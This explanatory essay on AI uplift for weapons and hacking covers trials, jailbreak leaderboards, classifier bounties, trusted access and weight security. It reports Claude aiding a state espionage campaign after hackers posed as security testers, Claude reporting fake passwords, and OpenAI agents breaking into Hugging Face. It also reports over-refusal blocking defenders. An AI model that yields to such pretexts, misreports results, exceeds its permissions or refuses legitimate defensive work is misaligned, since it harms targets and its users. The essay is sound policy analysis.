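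## How much AI adds to what an attacker can do

Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much AI increases a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task. If uplift is close to zero, attackers can do about as well without a model, so filters, user vetting and security for model weights prevent little harm. If it is large, a lapse in any of these safeguards could lead to deaths.

### How researchers measure uplift

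To measure how much AI adds to what an attacker can do, researchers give volunteers a harmless task that requires skills similar to those needed to make a weapon, because no ethics board would allow a study in which people tried to make a real one. They randomly assign some volunteers to use AI. The others, the control group, have only what an attacker would have without AI, usually the internet. The researchers define success beforehand so that nobody can change the standard after seeing the results.

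The control group is needed because much of the information a model provides is already on the web. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, argues in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that typing a question and getting a complete answer is still starkly different from searching for the pieces yourself and probably failing. That sounds right, but we can't tell from it how many more people would succeed with a model's help.

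Uplift can be given as a ratio or as a difference, but a ratio means little without the starting figure. If AI raises an attacker's chance of success from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000, it triples the chance, but almost all attackers still fail. An increase from 20% to 40% only doubles the chance but adds 20 successes for every 100 attempts.

A study that uses a stand-in task for a real attack can overstate or understate uplift, the help AI gives an attacker. It overstates uplift if the task leaves out the hard parts, as a written exam does when the real difficulty is manual skill, or if the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would have to buy without attracting attention. It understates uplift if the volunteers have too little time (a fanatic might practise for a year), don't care much about succeeding, or haven't learned to use the model well.

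### A trial at the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The 153 participants, recruited in the Boston area, were mostly undergraduates and had very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they spent four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory attempting tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

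Seventy-seven of the volunteers could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Staff did not teach anyone how to do the tasks. The volunteers got a goal and a list of available materials, some of them irrelevant, and had to work out the rest.

To succeed, participants had to complete three core tasks: keep human cells alive and multiplying, assemble pieces of DNA correctly, and produce a harmless virus. Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those without (6.6%) succeeded.

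A difference of one person is not evidence that AI hinders novices. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants can change the result when so few succeed. Hong and colleagues calculate that, for the core sequence, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success.

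Hong and colleagues therefore also looked at smaller steps, where more people succeeded. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 stages tracked across the tasks, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage. In an analysis they had not planned before the trial, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean AI moderately hindered people, to 2.62.

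So the trial makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models for eight weeks, but it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none. The result was still informative, because specialists and practised forecasters had predicted that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. One of the trial's organisers wrote in a METR (2026) post that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

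Over the eight weeks, the volunteers with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Keeping cells free of contamination is probably easier to learn by watching someone do it.

### Why tests on paper show more

Results from written tests are much more alarming. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use several language models with novices who had only the internet, on biology questions they could work on for up to 13 hours. On one test of knowledge about human pathogens, the novices with models scored about four times as high as those without. On several tests, the novices with models beat experts.

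Novices using models would often have done even better by copying the models' answers. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives figures for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with models averaged 28%, and the latest models on their own scored between 55% and 61%, about twice the novices' score.

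Anthropic's own trial was also a test on paper. It seems to be the basis for the chief executive's statement that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Anthropic's model Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps.

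*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. It also lists two trials from 2024, one of them Anthropic's, that found no significant uplift. Models therefore seem to have become better at this kind of help, although the trials differ too much to show how quickly.

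A trial of written plans cannot support Amodei's phrase "the likelihood of success", because a plan can score well and still fail. A plan that gets nine steps out of ten right may earn 90% of the marks, but it produces nothing if the mistake in the tenth is fatal to the project. The bench trial's main result gave no partial credit. When Hong and colleagues did count partial progress, they too found that AI helped, so the two trials conflict less than they seem to. Both are consistent with AI helping people to plan, get started and get further, but much less often helping them to finish.

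### What newer models may change

The models in the bench trial are more than a year old, and as of early November 2026 nobody appears to have published a similar trial with newer ones. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans compared the volunteers' chat logs from the original trial with their laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task.

In that task, people first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set, which takes no manual skill. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered wrong pieces along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had both the right pieces and the right method. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of those 29. The original count had implied a success rate of only 21%, which suggested that poor manual skill was the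 main problem.

That 41% may overstate how skilled beginners are at the bench, since those who chose their materials correctly were probably also more careful there. The finding still matters for forecasts, because bad advice from a model is much easier to fix than a lack of practice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

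Other tests suggest that current models still lack some of an experienced scientist's judgement. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 40% of the marking criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed. A person with some training could supply such hints, but a beginner probably couldn't. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* says that tests built from charts and images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work, where experiments fail and observations conflict.

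Anthropic's system cards, which report test results for each new model, are the best public source on how much 2026 models could help someone make a weapon. They use two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type.

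In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be sure whether its Mythos 5 model had reached CB-1, and treated the model as if it had. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

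The chemical results were more striking than the biological ones. Specialists who probed Mythos 5 for help with chemical weapons mostly rated it at or near the level of a specialist. In a separate trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three used only the internet. The overall uplift was moderate. The resulting plans looked plausible, but they depended on untested physics and on scaling up production, problems the model couldn't solve. The control group of three was too small to measure the uplift precisely.

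In the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, biologists gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero. No expert had yet rated any Anthropic model as equal to a world-leading expert. Anthropic again concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, partly because it makes mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch.

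Beginners are the least able to catch a model's mistakes. This may be why models seem to give experts some help even when they add little for novices. The lack of any published bench trial with experts is therefore a serious gap. Experts are much rarer than beginners, but each starts much closer to success.

### Which obstacles stopped Aum Shinrikyo

Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio researcher, says in TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* that a lack of the right expertise is one of the main reasons past attempts to make biological weapons failed. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the sarin attack in Tokyo, is a good test of this because it had so many other resources: thousands of followers, a great deal of money, trained scientists, its own buildings, and companies that could buy equipment for it.

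Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax attack failed largely through ignorance. In 1993, members of the cult released the bacterium from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but they chose a strain that vets use to vaccinate animals. A competent adviser could have told them it wouldn't work. Neighbours complained about the smell, and nobody is known to have fallen ill.

Aum's chemists did know how to make sarin, and the cult killed eight people with it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, but it had trouble with production, organisation and delivery. The cult built a plant to make sarin by the tonne, but the plant leaked, broke down and never worked at that scale. In March 1995 the leaders expected a police raid, so their chemists made a small, impure batch in a hurry. The cult also had no effective way to spread the sarin through the trains. A better batch, or a better way to spread it, would have killed many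 more people.

A model that answered honestly would have removed the first obstacle. It might also have helped with the plant by suggesting why a stage kept failing. But a model can't do physical work such as welding pipes, and the chemists who tested Mythos 5 found that it stopped being useful when it came to scaling up.

AI might help attackers with organisation more than one would expect. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 thought it very strong at logistics and at the practical side of running a secret operation. A group that relied on a model for advice would also need fewer scientists, and so would have fewer people who might quarrel, reveal the plan or leave. Its leaders would still have to take the advice, which cult leaders often don't.

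Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that removing an obstacle or two changes little when every step must succeed. A project with seven steps, each with an even chance of working, succeeds about 0.8% of the time. If AI made one step 1.4 times as likely to work, the best estimate from the bench trial, the overall chance would rise to only about 1.1%.

But if AI helps by the same amount at *every* step, each step has a 70% chance of success instead of 50%, and the whole project succeeds about 8% of the time, ten times as often as without AI. Small gains compound quickly if a model is useful throughout, but hardly at all if it helps only with the reading. Olvera thinks the second case is closer to the truth, because the later steps are mostly physical. The bench trial gives her some support. If the estimate of 1.4 had applied independently to each of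 the three core tasks, the success rate would have nearly tripled, and no such effect appeared. However, the trial covered only a few of the steps and used models whose advice was often wrong.

### Hacking has fewer physical obstacles

Hacking happens almost entirely on computers, so a model can carry out the work itself as well as give advice. How much AI adds to a hacker's abilities therefore depends less on the hacker's own skill, and researchers can measure much of it by testing models without human users.

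The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, from first looking around to gaining full control. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier relative of Mythos 5, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the network had no staff to respond to the intrusion, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over a well-defended company's network.

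AISI also estimates the length of hacking tasks that models can reliably complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It first estimated that this length doubled about every eight months, which is almost threefold growth in a year. In early 2026 it shortened its estimate of the doubling time to under five months, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year. The strongest models AISI tested in spring 2026 were ahead of even the faster trend.

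OpenAI's decision in September to class Astra as "Critical" is consistent with this. The company was judging its own product, but it had a reason to avoid that rating, which led to limits on who could use Astra's full abilities. If OpenAI is right, a person with full access to Astra gets help that very few human hackers could provide.

Bengio and colleagues note that, according to AI companies' own analyses, criminals and state-linked groups use AI to assist in cyber operations. The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and described that November. The company attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

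The operators got Claude to cooperate by posing as security testers. They left it to explore the targets' networks, look for weak points, write and run attacks, collect passwords and sort through stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The operators chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, such as to approve the move from scouting to breaking in or to decide what data to take. They also had to check Claude's claims, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret.

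Critics in the security industry doubted parts of this account. Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other defenders confirm it or look for the same intruders, and a company that sells AI benefits from describing its product as powerful. The attackers also relied mostly on common hacking tools that anyone can download. Dan Tentler, of the security firm Phobos Group, asked why models would obey attackers so readily when everyone else gets refusals and invented answers.

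The doubts are reasonable, but they are more about how much of the work was automated than about whether the group used Claude. The case is weaker evidence about uplift than its fame suggests, because there is no control group. A state's hackers could probably have broken into some of these organisations without Claude. Claude saved them labour, which a state can usually find elsewhere. The same saving would matter much more to a small gang, but Anthropic's account provides no evidence about that.

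On present evidence, AI helps attackers more with hacking than with biological attacks. This is somewhat reassuring for people mainly worried about mass death, but less so for people who run hospital computer systems.

### Attacks in which people used AI

A few attackers are known to have consulted chatbots. On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information that was already public, along with warnings. In May 2025, a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. Investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

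Both men seem to have used AI roughly as earlier attackers used search engines, and nobody knows whether they would have failed without it. The cases show that people planning violence will use a chatbot when they have one, but neither case came close to a catastrophe. Amodei says none of the attacks he knows of involved biology, and Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project or carried one out by itself.

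This record should lower our estimate of the present danger a little, but it is weak evidence about the next few years. Strong models have been available for only a short time, their makers block many requests for help with weapons, and a serious biological project would take months and might go unnoticed until it succeeded or failed.

### The trial that would settle it

The most useful evidence would come from repeating the bench trial with the best current models. Volunteers should first have time to learn to use the models well, since 40% of the AI group in 2025 never uploaded a picture to one. They should also do the steps as one continuous project, unlike the 2025 volunteers.

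The number of people a trial needs depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect. The METR post suggests that a rise of 15 percentage points would have clearer implications for policy. By a standard calculation, about 80 people in each group would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise of that size from 6.6%, so a trial as large as the last one would be almost large enough. Detecting a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would take about 300 people in each group.

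METR reports that the 2025 trial took four people more than a year to organise and cost $1.9 million, far less than it costs to build a frontier model. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR therefore proposes a trial every six months, with separate trials for teams of experts. The expert trials would be harder to design, and researchers would have to treat the findings as potentially dangerous.

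If a trial large enough to detect a doubling in the completion rate found that skilled users of the best current model finished no more often than people with a search engine, there would be little reason to restrict what beginners can ask about biology, though experts would remain a worry. If a fifth or more of the model users finished, while the search-engine group stayed near 6%, anyone who wanted to leave such a model open to the public would have to explain what else would stop an attacker.

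## Whether safeguards and user screening keep attackers out

Developers protect hosted models with several safeguards, from trained refusals to trusted access. These safeguards rely on different information about the user, so each can catch attackers that another misses.

### What each layer has to go on

Suppose a man asks a hosted model to find a way into the software that runs a water company's pumps. He says the company has hired him to test its security.

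The model's training determines whether it refuses. Its answer can reflect everything in the conversation, including any documents the man supplies, but it can't call the water company to check his story, and it may have no record of what he asked last week. Claude helped the hackers in the GTG-1002 campaign after they told it much the same story.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a partial remedy. OpenAI trained Astra to follow a second, stricter set of limits, which the company switches on for accounts it considers high-risk. Astra then refuses most "dual-use" hacking work, which could serve either defence or attack. But this only helps if something else has already identified the account as risky.

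Filters on inputs and outputs are separate programs from the model, so a story that gets the model to help won't necessarily get past them. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from its filters so that both are less likely to fail on the same request. A filter that reads only text can still miss harmful content that is worded indirectly, so OpenAI also uses classifiers that monitor activations, the numbers inside the model as it works out an answer. If the classifiers find signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses it while another check determines whether to release it. None of these safeguards can confirm that a user who claims to work for a water company really does.

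Monitoring across conversations would help against an attacker who asked about pump controllers on Monday, about hiding his location on Tuesday and about a water company's night shift on Wednesday. OpenAI expects attackers to spread harmful work across sessions, accounts and products. But it can link requests only if it knows they come from the same person, and it can't see what that person asks another company's model. Even within OpenAI's own service, its monitor for misbehaving agents can't connect some of the requests that programmers send, because nothing in them identifies the conversation they belong to.

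The company can close a suspicious account once it finds one, but the man can open another unless the company checks identities. An identity check establishes his name but not his intentions, and it doesn't help if he has taken over an honest customer's account. For a request like his, the most important information comes from outside the conversation, such as who employs him and whether the employer vouches for the work. Trusted access goes further than an identity check by using this information.

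### Four models and 1,500 attempts

Until recently, most developers tested their own safeguards by their own standards, so outsiders couldn't compare them. FAR.AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, ran the same tests on several companies' models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for July 2026. The researchers assembled jailbreaks from 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources, and tried them on requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They tested each model with 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester had put together.

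Timm and colleagues first tested each combination on eight requests per field and dropped any that failed on more than half. They tested the rest on 24 new requests and then on the full set of 72. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least three-quarters of the full set in at least one field. An answer counted as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist.

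| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts | In 500 expert-guided attempts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Someone trying combinations at random on Grok 4.5 would need about 16 attempts on average to find one that works, whereas more than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked. The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking the models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

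FAR.AI's public summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), exaggerates one result by saying that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field. The technical report required success in only one field. In biology, the field that matters most for mass death, the expert's combinations produced no universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, down from ten for the older Grok 4.3.

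That improvement may be smaller than it looks. Programs graded the answers, and when people checked a sample, the programs had missed about a third of the real successes in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks, but say this doesn't affect how the models compare.

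They also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, so a model could fail this test by giving confident but wrong instructions that might not help an attacker much. Timm and colleagues cite research suggesting that jailbreaks no longer make the most capable models noticeably less competent, so developers shouldn't rely on jailbroken models giving wrong answers.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't show that these models have no universal jailbreaks. There are more than 100 million possible combinations. If one in a million worked, there would be over 100 universal jailbreaks, but 1,000 random attempts would have only about a one-in-1,000 chance of finding any. An attacker searching at random would have the same trouble, which is why the estimated cost is so high. But the $14,000 estimate, which is only a lower limit, is an amount a terrorist group could easily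 afford and less than half the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues' imaginary novice might have.

A skilled attacker would adjust his approach to the model's responses rather than search at random. Timm and colleagues left out such adaptive attacks because running them against every model and request would have cost too much, though they note that these attacks can be the most effective against well-defended models.

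### What experts manage in a few hours

The UK's AISI tests safeguards adaptively, with specialists who pose as attackers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

Jailbreaking has become harder, at least in biology. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public jailbreak to the earlier model. The later one took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Protection was weaker in other fields. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk, Xander Davies, whose team does this testing, puts the time needed at five hours for biological misuse and ten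 minutes for other harmful content.

More capable models weren't reliably better protected. When AISI compared models' scores on a science exam with their resistance to attacks, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes the rest mostly to how much effort developers put into safeguards. This fits FAR.AI's finding that similar models from rival companies differ widely in their resistance.

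A later case shows that the method of testing matters. In spring 2026, AISI tested GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards at OpenAI's request, and its experts found a universal jailbreak after six hours. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem. When FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 about two months later, none of its 1,500 fixed combinations was universal. OpenAI's changes may explain some of the difference, but a model can resist a long list of ready-made attacks and still be jailbroken by someone who works on it for several hours.

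More recently, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests measure the model's own refusals with the other safeguards switched off. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage if OpenAI generated the prompts by attacking its earlier models, as it did for the jailbreak tests described in its system card. Half the prompts in the system card tests came from an attacking program that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, so Astra hadn't simply learned to recognise the attacks.

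These results are hard to compare because the testers define "universal" differently. FAR.AI requires success on three-quarters of the requests in one field, while Anthropic's trials have required answers to every question on a short list. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, has released a first framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards.

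### Anthropic's trials of its filters

Anthropic has published the most detailed trials of a single layer of safeguards. In early 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the company described "constitutional classifiers", filters trained on examples that a model generates from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded.

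That version was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power. Anthropic built a lighter one and tested it on 10,000 jailbreak attempts written by a model. The filters cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased computing use by about 24%.

Anthropic then challenged the public to break the lighter version. In about a week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. An attacker needs only one working jailbreak and can share it with others. The filters made attacks much harder, but they still failed within days once several hundred people had a reason to try.

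The next version, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described in January 2026, screens all traffic with a check that takes little computation and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that takes more. It refused about one request in 2,000 on real traffic and used a fortieth as much computation as a simpler design they compared it with. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model.

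A month later, Davies and other researchers published an automated attack that did produce universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers, the first to do so without human help. It is one of the adaptive attacks that FAR.AI left out. It triggers the filters many times before it succeeds, so the researchers recommend monitoring patterns across many requests. An attacker who uses it on one account should be easy to notice and ban before succeeding. Filters that look weak on their own may work well if someone acts on the alarms, and trials that let people fail thousands of times without losing their accounts probably make attacks look easier than they are.

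These trials are good evidence that filters can stop most people with tolerable drawbacks, but weaker evidence about a state's hackers, who have more time than a volunteer and aren't motivated by a $15,000 prize.

### Letting in only people you trust

Filters can't determine whether a user is honest, so developers increasingly check who the user is. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now keep their most capable hacking configurations behind separate access levels.

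In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of releasing it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model, as Mozilla did with Firefox.

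OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, starts with a small group of testers and is meant to expand. Defenders who find a flaw often have to show that an attacker could exploit it so that busy engineers will repair it first. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such demonstrations with the usual safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, one level of the programme. For simulated attacks on a client's systems, the reported figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Astra still completed only 3.5% of a further set of hacking requests that went beyond what Daybreak Blue is meant to allow.

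Safeguards that blocked almost every request for a working exploit allow nearly all of them once OpenAI trusts the user, so an approved account is very valuable to an attacker. OpenAI lists stolen accounts among the threats it plans for.

The weakness of trusted access became public on 21 April 2026, within two weeks of Glasswing's launch, when Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside contractor's systems. It said it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems or affected Anthropic's own.

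Nearly everything else comes from the group. A member told Bloomberg that they got in on the day Anthropic announced the model, partly by using one member's access through work for a contractor. He said they had used the model regularly since then, wanted only to play with new models, and had avoided hacking tasks. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which are decent evidence that the group could use the model, but neither could show what the group had done with it before.

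If the account is true, the group got in without having to defeat a filter or steal the weights. They went through someone with a legitimate reason to be near the system, and whoever checked the organisations on Glasswing's list had no reason to check the group. It was probably lucky that they were hobbyists.

The risk of a breach grows with the number of organisations that have access. If each had a 2% chance of letting in an outsider in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one breach that year would be about one in five for a programme with 12 members and nearly two in three for one with 50. But a small programme leaves out most of the organisations that need help, such as a water company with old pump software. Developers can make a larger programme safer by monitoring trusted users as closely as strangers and by quickly cutting off an account when its activity changes.

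### What safeguards cost honest users

Strict safeguards can hinder defenders as well as attackers. When Hugging Face's staff investigated the July 2026 break-in, they wanted AI models to help with the forensic work, but commercial models refused. An investigator has to give the model the intruder's commands and ask what they do, which looks a lot like an attacker asking for help with the same commands.

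In this case, the safeguards hindered the defenders. The intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, so the agents must have been running without some of them. The people responding to the attack had to use fully guarded models. A criminal who uses an open-weight model with its refusals removed has the same advantage over defenders who use guarded models.

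Wrong refusals during an emergency do more damage than the average figures suggest, because they fall mostly on people whose honest work resembles an attack, such as security analysts, virologists and bomb-disposal trainers. These people help protect everyone else. A filter that wrongly blocks one request in 2,000 overall will hardly bother people who use a model to write letters, but it could block these specialists many times more often.

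Stricter training can have a similar effect. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most dangerous prompts, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 2.2% of the harmless prompts, twice as many as Sol. That trade-off seems worthwhile in biology. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's extra checks may also interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks that have little to do with hacking.

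Trusted access would help if defenders arranged it before they needed it. A small firm that discovers an intrusion can't wait a week for a developer to verify its staff. Developers could approve hospitals, water companies and emergency response firms in advance, although each approved organization would give attackers another way to get that access.

### Banning someone and telling nobody

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June, after its monitoring picked up conversations about violence. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, about a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. The company decided not to because it saw no credible and imminent plan to cause serious physical harm, its standard for reporting a user. It contacted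 the police after the shooting.

OpenAI later said that she had opened a second account after the ban, and that it would have reported her under the looser criteria it has since adopted. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the killings. The police already knew her, and might not have acted on an eight-month-old warning about conversations with a chatbot. There is also no good evidence that ChatGPT helped her carry out the attack.

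Still, the monitoring did identify someone who went on to kill. The company only closed her account, which mattered little because she could get another and didn't need a chatbot to shoot people. The people who might have spoken to her, searched her home or warned her school didn't have the information.

Banning an attacker without reporting him achieves more when he needs the model. A beginner who relies on it for months of advice about growing a virus would lose that help and have to start again elsewhere. But he would also learn that somebody had noticed him, and would probably be more careful next time. If another company's model is nearly as good and has safeguards that are much easier to break, as FAR.AI's results suggest is possible for some fields, the ban may delay him by only a few days.

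Reporting users to the police also has serious drawbacks. People write violent fiction, ask morbid questions and say terrible things when they are upset. If one in 1,000 flagged users would attack somebody, reporting all 1,000 would send the police to 999 people who wouldn't. Some of them would be in a mental health crisis that an armed visit could make worse. People who fear such a visit may also stop telling a chatbot, or anyone, what is on their minds. Companies therefore have good reason to have trained people review the cases and to set a fairly high bar for reporting general talk of violence.

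Those reasons for silence are much weaker when the suspected project is a biological weapon, because so few people have an innocent need for that kind of help and most of those who do can easily explain it. Such a project also leaves physical evidence that the police can find, such as equipment orders or a rented room with a freezer. A developer that detects this kind of user and only closes the account, without telling the police, gives up its best chance of stopping him.

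## Whether dangerous models can be kept from theft and copying

A developer can ban or report only the people who use its service. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or identity checks, and can train away its refusals.

A dangerous model can spread if a thief copies its weights, a rival trains another model to imitate its answers, or its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Theft gives an attacker the most, because he gets the whole model and can get it before the public does, but it is much harder than downloading a file. An imitation is only a partial copy, and published models are usually some months behind the best.

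### RAND's five levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. They sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should withstand | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
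| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

In outline, a developer at SL3 keeps every copy of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and gives very few people access to them. It hardens the software through which staff and customers use the model, so that nobody can extract the weights through it, and it runs an insider-threat programme. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own machines and laptops, though he expects developers to confine them to data centres.

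SL5 requires defending against a state that badly wants a model. Such a state could bribe a technician, tamper with a chip before delivery, or use software flaws that only its own agencies know about. Defenders would need isolated networks, hardware that runs the model without exposing the weights, and strict limits on how much data can leave the secured area.

Limits on outbound data can work because model weights are so large. A model with 700 billion weights takes up about 700 gigabytes at one byte each, so a thief who could send out only one gigabyte a day would need nearly two years. But a popular hosted model has to send its customers far more than a gigabyte of answers a day, so engineers would have to make sure that nothing else left by the same route.

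*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to set out requirements for SL5, with the aim of reaching it by 2028 or 2029. Its 43 controls focus on buildings, hardware and staff, because a company has to plan those years ahead. A company can replace a program in a week, but it can't easily rebuild a finished data centre or trace who handled its chips two years earlier.

A company couldn't reach this level of security through spending alone. Private firms don't see classified reports on what foreign spies are attempting, and Gekker and colleagues want governments to share them. They also want public investment in security measures that no company can justify commercially. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and facilities. He presents it partly as a way to give the United States the option of protecting its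 models from the most capable states if that became strategically important.

### What developers claim, and what Europe asks

In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says that the report relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify it.

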